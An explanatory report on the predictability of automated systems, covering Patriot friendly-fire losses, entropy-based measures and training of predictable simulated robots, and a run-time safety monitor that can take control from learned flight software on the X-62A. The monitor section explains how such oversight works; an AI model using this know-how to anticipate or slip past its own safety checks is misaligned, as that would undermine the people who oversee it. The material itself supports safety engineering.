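United States Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The British inquiry listed more contributory factors, and its account is more useful because each factor can be corrected separately.

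Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts the software's classification, the IFF and the human decision as three independent failures. The British findings suggest that they were linked, because the dead IFF transponder contributed to the other two failures. The software treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, and the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then relied on that classification.

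### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. Hawley believes the seeker searched for the missile, detected a Navy F/A-18 instead and steered the interceptor into it. The pilot,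 Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The official account differs slightly. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, military investigators found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Their public summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Hawley explains more, but his claim about the seeker is an inference, and Scharre reports that it is still unknown why the missile turned towards the jet.

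An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to cancel the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

Other crews had already had trouble with false tracks. In an article in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a battery, describes operators who could not tell whether the missiles on their screens were real. In a third incident, soon after the Tornado loss, an F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, but killed nobody.

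### Rare errors among thousands of flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed that eight engagements succeeded, and the board judged that the ninth probably did too. But about 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 30 days, so the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

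A rare error becomes likely over enough observations. Suppose a battery wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft once in every 500,000 observations. In a million observations, the expected number of errors is two. If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

| Observations of friendly aircraft | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
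| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 5,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A test with 10,000 observations would almost certainly miss this fault. The error rate is hypothetical, though, and in practice errors tend to cluster, because several batteries may watch the same jet and a broken transponder usually stays broken for the whole flight. A commander therefore can't treat a million observations as a million independent trials.

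Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. Those two losses were 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. The two figures differ so much because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles at defended areas, and Patriot had engaged them all and still made the same two mistakes, only two of its 902 engagements, or about 0.2%, would have been against friendly aircraft.

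Patriot's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks. Intercepting a missile and leaving a friendly jet alone are separate functions, each with its own error rate. Firing interceptors at target missiles measures how well Patriot intercepts missiles, but gives almost no information about how often it would fire on friendly jets. A commander in 2003 could be confident that Patriot would hit an incoming missile, but had no good way to predict when it would mistake a jet for one.

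The board thought that more than bad luck had caused the losses. Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently. It also found that air defence systems lacked the links needed to share tracks, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

### Why a human veto did not restore predictability

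Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scharre reports that an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. He writes that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so it could not have fired without a person's approval.

Requiring the crew to approve each shot may add little protection. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software mislabels a friendly aircraft once in 5,000 observations, and IFF fails to correct one in 100 of those mistakes. That leaves one uncorrected mistake in 500,000 observations, or two per million, the same rate as in the illustration above. If the crew catch nine in ten of these mistakes, the expected number of wrong shots per million observations falls from two to 0.2. If they approve whatever the screen shows, it stays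 at two, even though a human still makes the decision.

To catch a machine's mistakes, a person needs information that the machine lacks and time to use it. Scharre describes how a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The Patriot crew had no similar outside knowledge to help them question the symbol, and only about a minute to consider it.

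Crews also have trouble staying attentive. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep them alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People monitor poorly when almost nothing happens, and they lose skill when a machine does most of the work. They also have little reason to keep checking a system when their checks nearly always confirm that it was right.

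Calling this "bias" may blame the operators too much. Hawley says the crews in both losses did what the Army had trained them to do. The F/A-18 case also involved a misunderstanding about the machine's mode, which is different from trusting its classification too much. The officer tried to use the extra human step, but the order to get ready became an order to fire. Air defence systems had long required "positive human control", similar to the later Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined it. In practice, having a soldier at the console was often enough.

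People limited the damage by halting operations and changing the rules after each loss. Scharre argues that the conditions behind the F/A-18 loss were probably too rare to recur, but that the broad criteria and failed IFF behind the Tornado loss could easily have coincided again. If they had, a battery that nobody could stop might have shot down several more aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

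After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. The order made friendly airspace safer and Patriot's behaviour easier to predict, mainly because the batteries stopped firing. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

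The Army later added oversight to its engagement decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the Patriot's classifications. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in 2004.

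The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control and better links with other systems. Patriot's manufacturer has since worked on a new control display, the first redesign in decades according to Defense News. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* reports that the Army chose a common command system for its missile defences, starting with Patriot and a longer-range system called THAAD. A shared picture of the airspace would address the kind of isolation that affected the battery that shot down the Tornado, provided the equipment arrives before a battery starts operating.

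Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the losses. Hawley disagreed a year later. He said that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's account deserves more weight here because he led the Army's own effort to improve operators' vigilance and describes specific failures that remained.

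### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. His theory of normal accidents attributes this to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

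Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency supply did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took more than two hours to discover the open valve. The combination of these simple, preventable faults was very hard to foresee.

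The F/A-18 loss fits this theory well. Interference, automatic mode and the standby rule combined in a way that the officer did not understand, and the missile launched before anyone could work it out. Commanders had added the standby rule to prevent a repeat of the Tornado loss, but it gave the system one more state that people could misunderstand.

The Tornado loss fits less well, because exercises had already exposed the weakness of Mode 4 IFF. Hawley had also warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the losses, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Few people could have foreseen the exact sequence of events, but the type of accident was foreseeable, and the Army could have made it less likely.

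Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply to Perrow that some groups run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their usual examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Such groups study small failures before they grow and defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, and that no organisation can fully provide both. The researchers answer that a well-trained group can switch between the two as conditions change.

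Scharre's best evidence for the reply is SUBSAFE, a United States Navy programme that checks the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After it started SUBSAFE, it lost only one more by 2003, and the programme had not certified that submarine. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in those 40 years. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but SUBSAFE can't be credited with all of it because submarine technology also changed.

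The two positions are closer than they look. Perrow claimed that accidents will happen eventually, without specifying how often, and he agreed that people should work to reduce failures. An organisation that cuts losses from 13 to one saves a dozen crews without disproving his claim.

Hawley doubts that Patriot units belong among these organisations. Before 2003, their training rewarded crews for performing drills by rote, so they handled unusual cases as badly as the software did. Good practice in one part of a service also doesn't guarantee good practice in another. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Navy's Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, although its crew had the authority to hold fire. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces this shootdown and the Patriot losses to early decisions about software and to weak ties between developers and the people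 who later used the software.

Ding criticizes both theories for starting too late, after a military already has the machine. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision during long periods of continuous running. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it. The fault was not hard to understand, and better discipline in the battery would not have revealed it. A habit of learning from small failures could have helped if it had included the contractor as well as the crew.

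### Weapons that no crew can stop

The reply to Perrow relies largely on people who notice trouble during an operation and act on it. Scharre measures how much this matters by a weapon's damage potential, the harm it can do from the start of a failure until someone corrects it. He compares two weapons that attack radars. HARM, a missile that an aircrew fires at a known or likely target, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours, and its owners may be unable to recall it. Each can hit only one wrong target, but a drone with several missiles and no radio link could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and a fleet of identical drones could repeat the mistake.

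A design that combines automatic and human checks can keep a person's judgment where there is time for it. After the Patriot losses, the Army developed C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases. Its software automatically blocks fire in zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round. The software protects known aircraft even if the operator is inattentive, and the operator can catch a mistake the programmers did not expect. Unlike the safeguards around the Tornado, these two do not depend entirely on each other.

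When a weapon is out of contact, only the precautions taken before launch still apply. Engineers can check its design and manufacture as strictly as SUBSAFE checks a submarine's, and commanders can refuse to use it in untested conditions. Scharre doubts that many countries and military units would maintain such standards. After launch, nobody can question how the weapon classifies a target or call off an attack. Its owners therefore have to limit its search area, flying time and number of targets beforehand, so that an unforeseen mistake does less damage.

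## Entropy as a measure of predictability in simulated robots

Owners who have to set limits before they release a machine need to know how uncertain its behaviour is. Researchers often measure this with entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. If a robot can do several things, and the i-th has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and zero bits means the observer already knows the outcome.

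Suppose a patrol robot leaves its base every hour by one of four routes. If it chooses each with a probability of 25%, the entropy of each choice is 2 bits, and an observer would need two yes-or-no questions to learn the route, one to narrow four routes down to two and another to settle between those. If the robot takes route A 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, because an observer who always guesses A will be wrong only 3% of the time.

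The entropy of a single choice misses patterns over time. A robot that takes routes A, B, C and D in strict rotation also uses each of them 25% of the time, yet anyone who saw its last patrol can name the next one. The entropy rate accounts for this. It is the entropy of a whole sequence of T choices divided by T, as T grows very large:

h = lim (1/T) H(X₁, X₂, …, X_T)

The strict rotation has an entropy rate of zero, and independent random choices have a rate of 2 bits per patrol. A robot that moves on to the next route nine times in ten and otherwise repeats the previous route has a rate of 0.47 bits per patrol.

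Entropy is harder to interpret for positions and joint angles because they vary continuously. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Martius and Olbrich, 2018) explains that the entropy of such quantities depends on the resolution of the measurements. If a tester records a robot's position on a map with 5-metre squares instead of 10-metre squares, each old square becomes four new ones, and the entropy rises by about 2 bits although the robot drives exactly as before.

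A variant called differential entropy needs no squares, but it depends on the units and can be negative. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a half-metre strip, the differential entropy of its position is −1 bit in metres and 5.6 bits in centimetres. Testers can use such figures to rank robots only if they measured all the robots in the same way.

### Training robots to be predictable

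Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, tried to train predictability into simulated robots. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. Ordinary versions ignore predictability, and many add randomness so that the software explores more. The team instead made the software maximise

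expected total reward − k × entropy rate

Later rewards count less toward the total than early ones. The weight k sets how much reward the software should give up for a lower entropy rate. The tasks were civilian and all the robots were simulated, so the results are evidence about the method but provide little evidence about any military robot.

The entropy rate cannot be calculated directly because the true probabilities are unknown, so a neural network learns to predict the robot's next state from its current state and chosen action. The reported entropy rate is the average logarithm of the squared prediction error over a run.

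This calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which the team calls a strong assumption. It fails, for example, when a robot is equally likely to pass a rock one metre to the left or one metre to the right. The true uncertainty is one bit. The network predicts the average of the two paths, which runs straight through the rock, so it is wrong by one metre every time. If the robot passes a larger rock ten metres to either side, the true uncertainty is still one bit, but the estimate rises by 4.6.

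The main test used a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". The baseline was PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, without the penalty. For each setting the team trained ten controllers and ran each one 50 times. These are the results with random choice of actions switched off, with each reward as a share of the baseline's:

| Weight k | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy rate | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: entropy rate |
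|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 0.74 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 109% | −0.16 | 106% | 0.27 | 99% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 72% | −0.20 | 87% | −0.41 | 103% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 57% | −1.51 | 53% | −4.77 | 110% | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 39% | −1.98 | 40% | −6.44 | 86% | −0.97 |

These entropy rates are differential and use natural logarithms, so they are not comparable with the patrol robot's values, which are in bits. A fall of 1 means the typical squared prediction error shrank by a factor of about 2.7.

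The table's columns show how each robot trades reward for predictability as the weight increases. The first step, to a weight of 0.05, reduced the walker's typical squared error by a factor of about 2.5 with no visible loss of reward. The small gains in reward are not meaningful, because the walker's baseline reward averaged 3,145 with a spread of 1,428. Further steps greatly reduced the reward of both the walker and the ant. At 0.25, the ant's squared error was about 200 times smaller than the baseline's, but it had lost nearly half its reward. The half-cheetah lost no reward at the same weight, so a weight that suits one robot may severely impair another's performance.

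Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the rewards as near-optimal, depending on the weight. This is accurate for the smallest weight but not for the largest, at which two of the three robots lost about 60% of their reward. The ant's runs also became longer, from an average of 808 steps to 986, while its reward per step fell by two-thirds. Its movements stayed within a tiny range, so the simplest explanation is that it fell over less because it hardly went anywhere.

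In a simulated highway test, the penalty made cars slow down and stop overtaking. With a penalty weight of 1, average speed was 10% lower than with PPO and reward per step was 9% lower, but total reward was 11% higher because the runs lasted longer. At a roundabout, the cars kept up a constant high speed because this got them out of the main source of uncertainty sooner, so making them more predictable did not make them more cautious. One very predictable driver earned an average reward of 18 there, while less predictable ones reached 29.

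In two smaller tasks, the software lowered its uncertainty by changing its surroundings or avoiding part of them. On a grid with moving obstacles, it learned to give up a little reward to use a switch that stopped them. On another grid, part of the floor was slippery and turned the robot in a random direction 35% of the time. Controllers with the penalty consistently went around the slippery part, which the ordinary controllers did not learn to do.

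Later work also found that a light penalty need not reduce performance and can even improve it. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) penalised the entropy of a robot's sequence of actions, given the states it passed through. They trained controllers for simulated robots on six walking, running and standing tasks. On all six, these controllers scored higher on average than controllers trained with the same algorithm but no penalty, though the margin was small on two. On a humanoid walking task, the average was 479 with the penalty and 317 without it.

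The more predictable controllers also coped better with some changes. When the team halved the robots' mass, these controllers kept 75.5% of their score, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary controllers. Under the heaviest sensor noise, however, a rival method kept slightly more of its score than the predictable controllers did.

You et al. tried only two light weights on simplicity when they tuned the method for these comparisons. In a separate test on one task, they raised the weight a hundredfold and found that a standard compression program could then store the robot's movements in half the space. They did not report the reward at that setting, so their results show the trade-off between reward and simplicity only for light weights. They also warn that a preference for simple behaviour can hurt in tasks that demand unpredictability, such as poker. A patrol that an enemy is trying to ambush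 also needs to be unpredictable.

### Who is predicting, and what

The entropy rates that Jarne Ornia and colleagues report measure how predictable a robot is to a very well-informed observer. Their neural network receives the robot's exact state and the action its controller has chosen, and it predicts only one short step ahead. By that standard, the patrol robot that chooses among four routes at random is perfectly predictable, because anyone who knows it has chosen route C also knows where it will go.

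This shortcut works for their purpose because, as they prove, a deterministic controller that minimises the simpler quantity also minimises the true entropy rate. The proof does not hold for maximising the entropy rate, so an army couldn't train an unpredictable patrol robot just by changing the sign of k.

The entropy also depends on what the observer needs to predict. If all four routes reach the gate within ten minutes, a guard who only needs to know whether the robot will arrive in time faces no uncertainty. Someone who needs to know which route it will take faces 2 bits of uncertainty. A farmer on route B who wants to know whether the robot will pass the house faces 0.81 bits, since the probability is one in four.

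A robot can be predictable to its commander and unpredictable to its enemy because the two have different information. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows something relevant. It is zero for a commander who has a secret list of the robot's routes, drawn in advance. An enemy without the list still faces the uncertainty that Blackburn and colleagues wanted, which is 2 bits for four equally likely routes. If a spy tells the enemy that the robot will avoid route D tonight, the enemy's uncertainty falls to 1.58 bits.

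A robot with higher entropy can still be easier to ambush, because the risk depends more on the probability of its most likely route than on its entropy. A robot that takes one route half the time and divides the rest equally among eight others has an entropy of 2.5 bits, but an enemy who waits on its most likely route will meet it on 50% of patrols. An enemy who waits on one route of the robot with four equally likely routes will meet it on only 25% of patrols, although its entropy is lower, at 2 bits.

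A thief cares instead about when the patrol will arrive. The simulated attackers in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) try to stay in one place for a set time without the patrol visiting. In *Random Walks with Traversal Costs*, Le, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier methods planned patrols for either efficiency or a high entropy rate. They propose a "surprise index" based on the standard deviation of the patrol's arrival times divided by their mean. Maximising it favours patrols that return often on average but at irregular intervals.

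Three ways of scheduling the hourly patrol show the difference. In each, the robot takes route A once every four hours on average. The thief waits on route A until the robot has passed, and then needs the next three patrols to take other routes.

| Schedule | Entropy rate, bits per patrol | Standard deviation of the gap ÷ mean gap | Most patrols in a row that can miss route A | Thief's chance of success |
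|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| All four routes once per round, in random order | 1.15 | 0.40 | 6 | 63% |
| Independent random choice each hour | 2 | 0.87 | No limit | 42% |

Independent choices are the hardest for the thief to exploit, but they can leave a route unwatched for a long time. The chance that ten patrols in a row all miss route A is about 6%. The shuffled rounds are a compromise. They guarantee a visit to every route in every round, but if the robot takes route A first, a thief who knows the system can be certain that the next three patrols will go elsewhere. Commanders should therefore test a schedule against an opponent who knows the method but not the list.

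People near a robot may also need to work out where it is going. Roboticists call a movement predictable if an observer who knows the goal can anticipate the path, and legible if an observer who sees the path can work out the goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) expresses predictability as the probability of the path given the goal, and legibility as the probability of the goal given the path.

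A robot's movement can be predictable without revealing its goal early. In an example from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), a robot reaches straight for one of two adjacent targets. The movement is efficient and predictable, but an onlooker can't tell early on which target it will reach. Curving to one side early would reveal the target but lengthen the path. The same trade-off applies to a supply robot approaching two neighbouring gates. A straight path makes it hard for an enemy to tell which gate the robot will use, but also for friendly guards who haven't been told which one to open.

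An observer who knows a robot's goal may still mispredict its path. Calculations often assume that the observer and the robot agree on what makes a path good, for instance that it should be as short as possible. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that people may not share the robot's criteria. It proposes collecting demonstrations of the movements people would choose or endorse, and using their corrections while the robot acts. For example, a soldier may expect a robot to keep well away from a wounded man and be alarmed when it takes the shortest path past him.

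### What a low entropy can hide

A robot that drives into the same ditch on every patrol has an entropy of zero. If the designer's reward omits something important, a heavier penalty on entropy can make the robot repeat the resulting mistake more consistently.

It can also be hard to predict when a robot with predictable behaviour will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that always returns the same label. Its output is trivial to predict, but predicting when it will be wrong is as hard as the original classification problem. If a sentry robot labels every approaching vehicle "friendly" and 10% are hostile, the entropy of its label is zero. But its commander cares about whether the label is correct, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

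Any estimate also holds only for the conditions sampled. Jarne Ornia et al. tested their controllers in the same simulators used to train them. You et al. ran a better test by changing the robots' mass and adding noise, but they measured how much reward the robots kept, not how predictable the robots remained.

Rare disasters barely change a robot's entropy, just as they barely change its mean time between failures. Suppose a robot follows its usual route on 9,999 patrols out of 10,000 and drives into a crowd on the remaining one. Its entropy is about 0.0015 bits per patrol. A harmless robot that passes a lamp post on the left or the right with equal probability has an entropy of one bit per patrol, so by this measure it looks far less predictable.

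The estimate in the reinforcement-learning experiment has the same problem. It averages logarithms, which reduces the effect of large errors. If one prediction in 10,000 is wrong by a thousand times the usual amount, the estimated entropy rate rises by only about 0.001, while the plain average of the squared errors becomes about 100 times larger. Testers could publish the largest errors, and the conditions in which they occurred, alongside the average.

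### Scoring forecasts instead

Another approach is to ask someone to forecast what the robot will do, or whether it will succeed, and compare the forecasts with the results. The Brier score makes this comparison for forecasts of success. The approach requires no access to the robot's software, and the forecaster can be the soldier who will work with the robot.

Suppose a forecaster gives each route a probability, and the penalty after each patrol is −log₂ of the probability given to the route the robot took. The lowest possible average penalty equals the entropy, which is 0.24 bits for the robot that takes route A 97% of the time. A soldier who doesn't know the robot's habit and gives every route 25% will average 2 bits, as if the robot chose at random. Training the soldier could remove 1.76 bits of this penalty without any change to the robot.

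*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes how Burnell and colleagues tried to predict which navigation tasks each virtual agent would complete in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on tests of animal intelligence. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176. A statistical model that used just the agent's identity and the size, distance and position of the reward improved it to 0.154. Using every recorded feature of the task improved it only slightly more, to 0.148.

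The competition also had a trade-off between success and predictability. The entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than its rival Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. A buyer might reasonably prefer Juohmaru for work where an unexpected failure would have serious consequences.

Good forecasts can make an imperfect machine more useful. In another example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a separate program predicted whether language models would succeed at tidying data. Rejecting the tasks to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, so the success rate on the remaining tasks rose from 55% to 69%. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but was available only after running the model. For a robot that may be too late, since the commander wants the forecast before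 sending it out.

Human predictions of what a robot will do matter most to a patrol, but people may not use the information they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that people's estimates of a question's difficulty predict how well language models will answer it, but that people make poor use of these estimates when they look for the models' errors. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests human prediction of robots more directly. Participants learned how two simulated robots behave on small grids, then tried to predict the robots' actions in new surroundings. One robot, a taxi, delivers a package, gains reward at recharge stations and loses it in mud. An army could give a robot's future crew a similar test, using streets and weather not included in their training.

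Forecast scores share some of entropy's weaknesses. If a crew always forecasts no chance of an accident and one happens in every 10,000 missions, the average Brier score is a nearly perfect 0.0001. The logarithmic penalty is stricter because it becomes infinite when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. But a forecast of 0.01% avoids the infinite penalty and still gives little practical warning. Forecasts about success also don't describe how the robot succeeds. A crew may correctly predict each time that the robot will reach the gate and still be unable to tell a farmer when the road will be clear.

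## A learned pilot behind a simple safety monitor in the X-62A aircraft

Engineers cannot easily predict everything that learned software will do, but they can pick out a few things it must never do and build a separate, simpler program to prevent them. The United States Air Force relied on such a program when it began letting learned software fly the X-62A in December 2022. The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), is a two-seat F-16 fighter jet that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used for more than two decades to test flight controls.

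The software came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the purpose was to show that a team could safely test such software in air combat (Defense One, 2024). DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the software went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years.

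### Twenty-one flights

The developers trained programs called agents by rewarding them for good flying in what Hefron described as "billions" of simulations. The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Training an agent only to win does not teach it to avoid turns that would damage a real jet. The developers added a rule against overloading before the first real flight.

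*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Engineers updated the flight controls overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A good flight was therefore limited evidence about how the updated agent would perform the next day.

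In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead gives the speed as Mach 2 and places all 21 flights before the dogfights. The lower speed has better support, because the school's deputy commandant gave it in the Air Force's video. Hefron declined to say who won because the results were classified.

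Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the agent at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. The Pentagon also said the team had trained and tested the agents to comply with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop gives a count of rule violations, so the claim of compliance is supported only by the officials' statements.

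The X-62A also has an automatic safeguard, so the pilots' record doesn't show that the agents stayed within the aircraft's limits by themselves. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The system was first proven in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. Because of the trips, the school could rate every test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

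A count of safety trips would be more informative than the fact that the switch went unused, just as a record of the operator's corrections is more informative for a steered robot. The official statement could have been the same whether the agent triggered a trip on every flight or never triggered one.

### The rule of one more step

Engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, because it checks a system while the system is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides it into three parts. A primary controller flies the mission and may be a person, a neural network or any other software. A backup controller can perform one or a few simple manoeuvres that bring the vehicle to safety. A monitor watches the vehicle and switches from the primary controller to the backup when necessary.

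The monitor's main difficulty is timing. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no brake can save it. So the monitor can't just check whether the vehicle is inside its limits. It has to check whether the backup could still keep it there, and it repeats this procedure many times a second:

1. Predict where the vehicle will be one step from now if it follows the primary controller's command.
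2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that point.
3. If the simulated recovery stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the vehicle can safely hold, allow the command. Otherwise, start the backup manoeuvre now.

The monitor takes over when waiting one more step would leave no safe recovery. A recovery is still available at that point because the monitor approved the previous step only after finding a safe recovery from where that step would leave the vehicle. This holds only if the vehicle starts in a recoverable position and behaves as the simulation predicts.

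Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second and its backup is a 5 g pull-up, meaning that the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. One g only cancels gravity. The other four slow the descent by about 39 m/s². The height lost before the sinking stops is the square of the sink rate divided by twice this figure:

100² ÷ (2 × 39.24) ≈ 127 m

If the aircraft needs one second to roll upright and begin the pull, it loses another 100 metres first. The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft drops below 227 metres plus a margin for errors. Ignoring the margin, suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, so the aircraft descends 10 metres between checks. At 240 metres the monitor can wait, because the aircraft will still be at 230 metres at the next check. At 230 metres it starts the recovery at once, because the aircraft would otherwise be at 220 metres by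 the next check. The formula treats the whole pull as vertical, which is a fair approximation only in a shallow dive.

This calculation does not depend on how the agent chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues therefore argue that checking safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the check when they change the controller. This helped the X-62A team, which rewrote its agents almost daily. The engineers still had to find out whether each new version flew well, but they could keep relying on the same safety trips.

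The monitor also changes what people need to predict. It may be impossible to predict whether the agent will turn left or right in the next second, so its entropy, as measured in the previous section, can stay high. An observer who trusts the monitor can still predict that the jet won't go below a certain height. That is enough for someone on the ground, but the pilot of a jet flying alongside also needs to know which way it will turn.

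### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Air Force had used the same principle to protect human pilots since 2014, when it began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a digital terrain map to continually predict the path the aircraft would take in the system's one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. If that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

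Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew what was wrong but could not move the jet's controls. He radioed the student three times, ordering him to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

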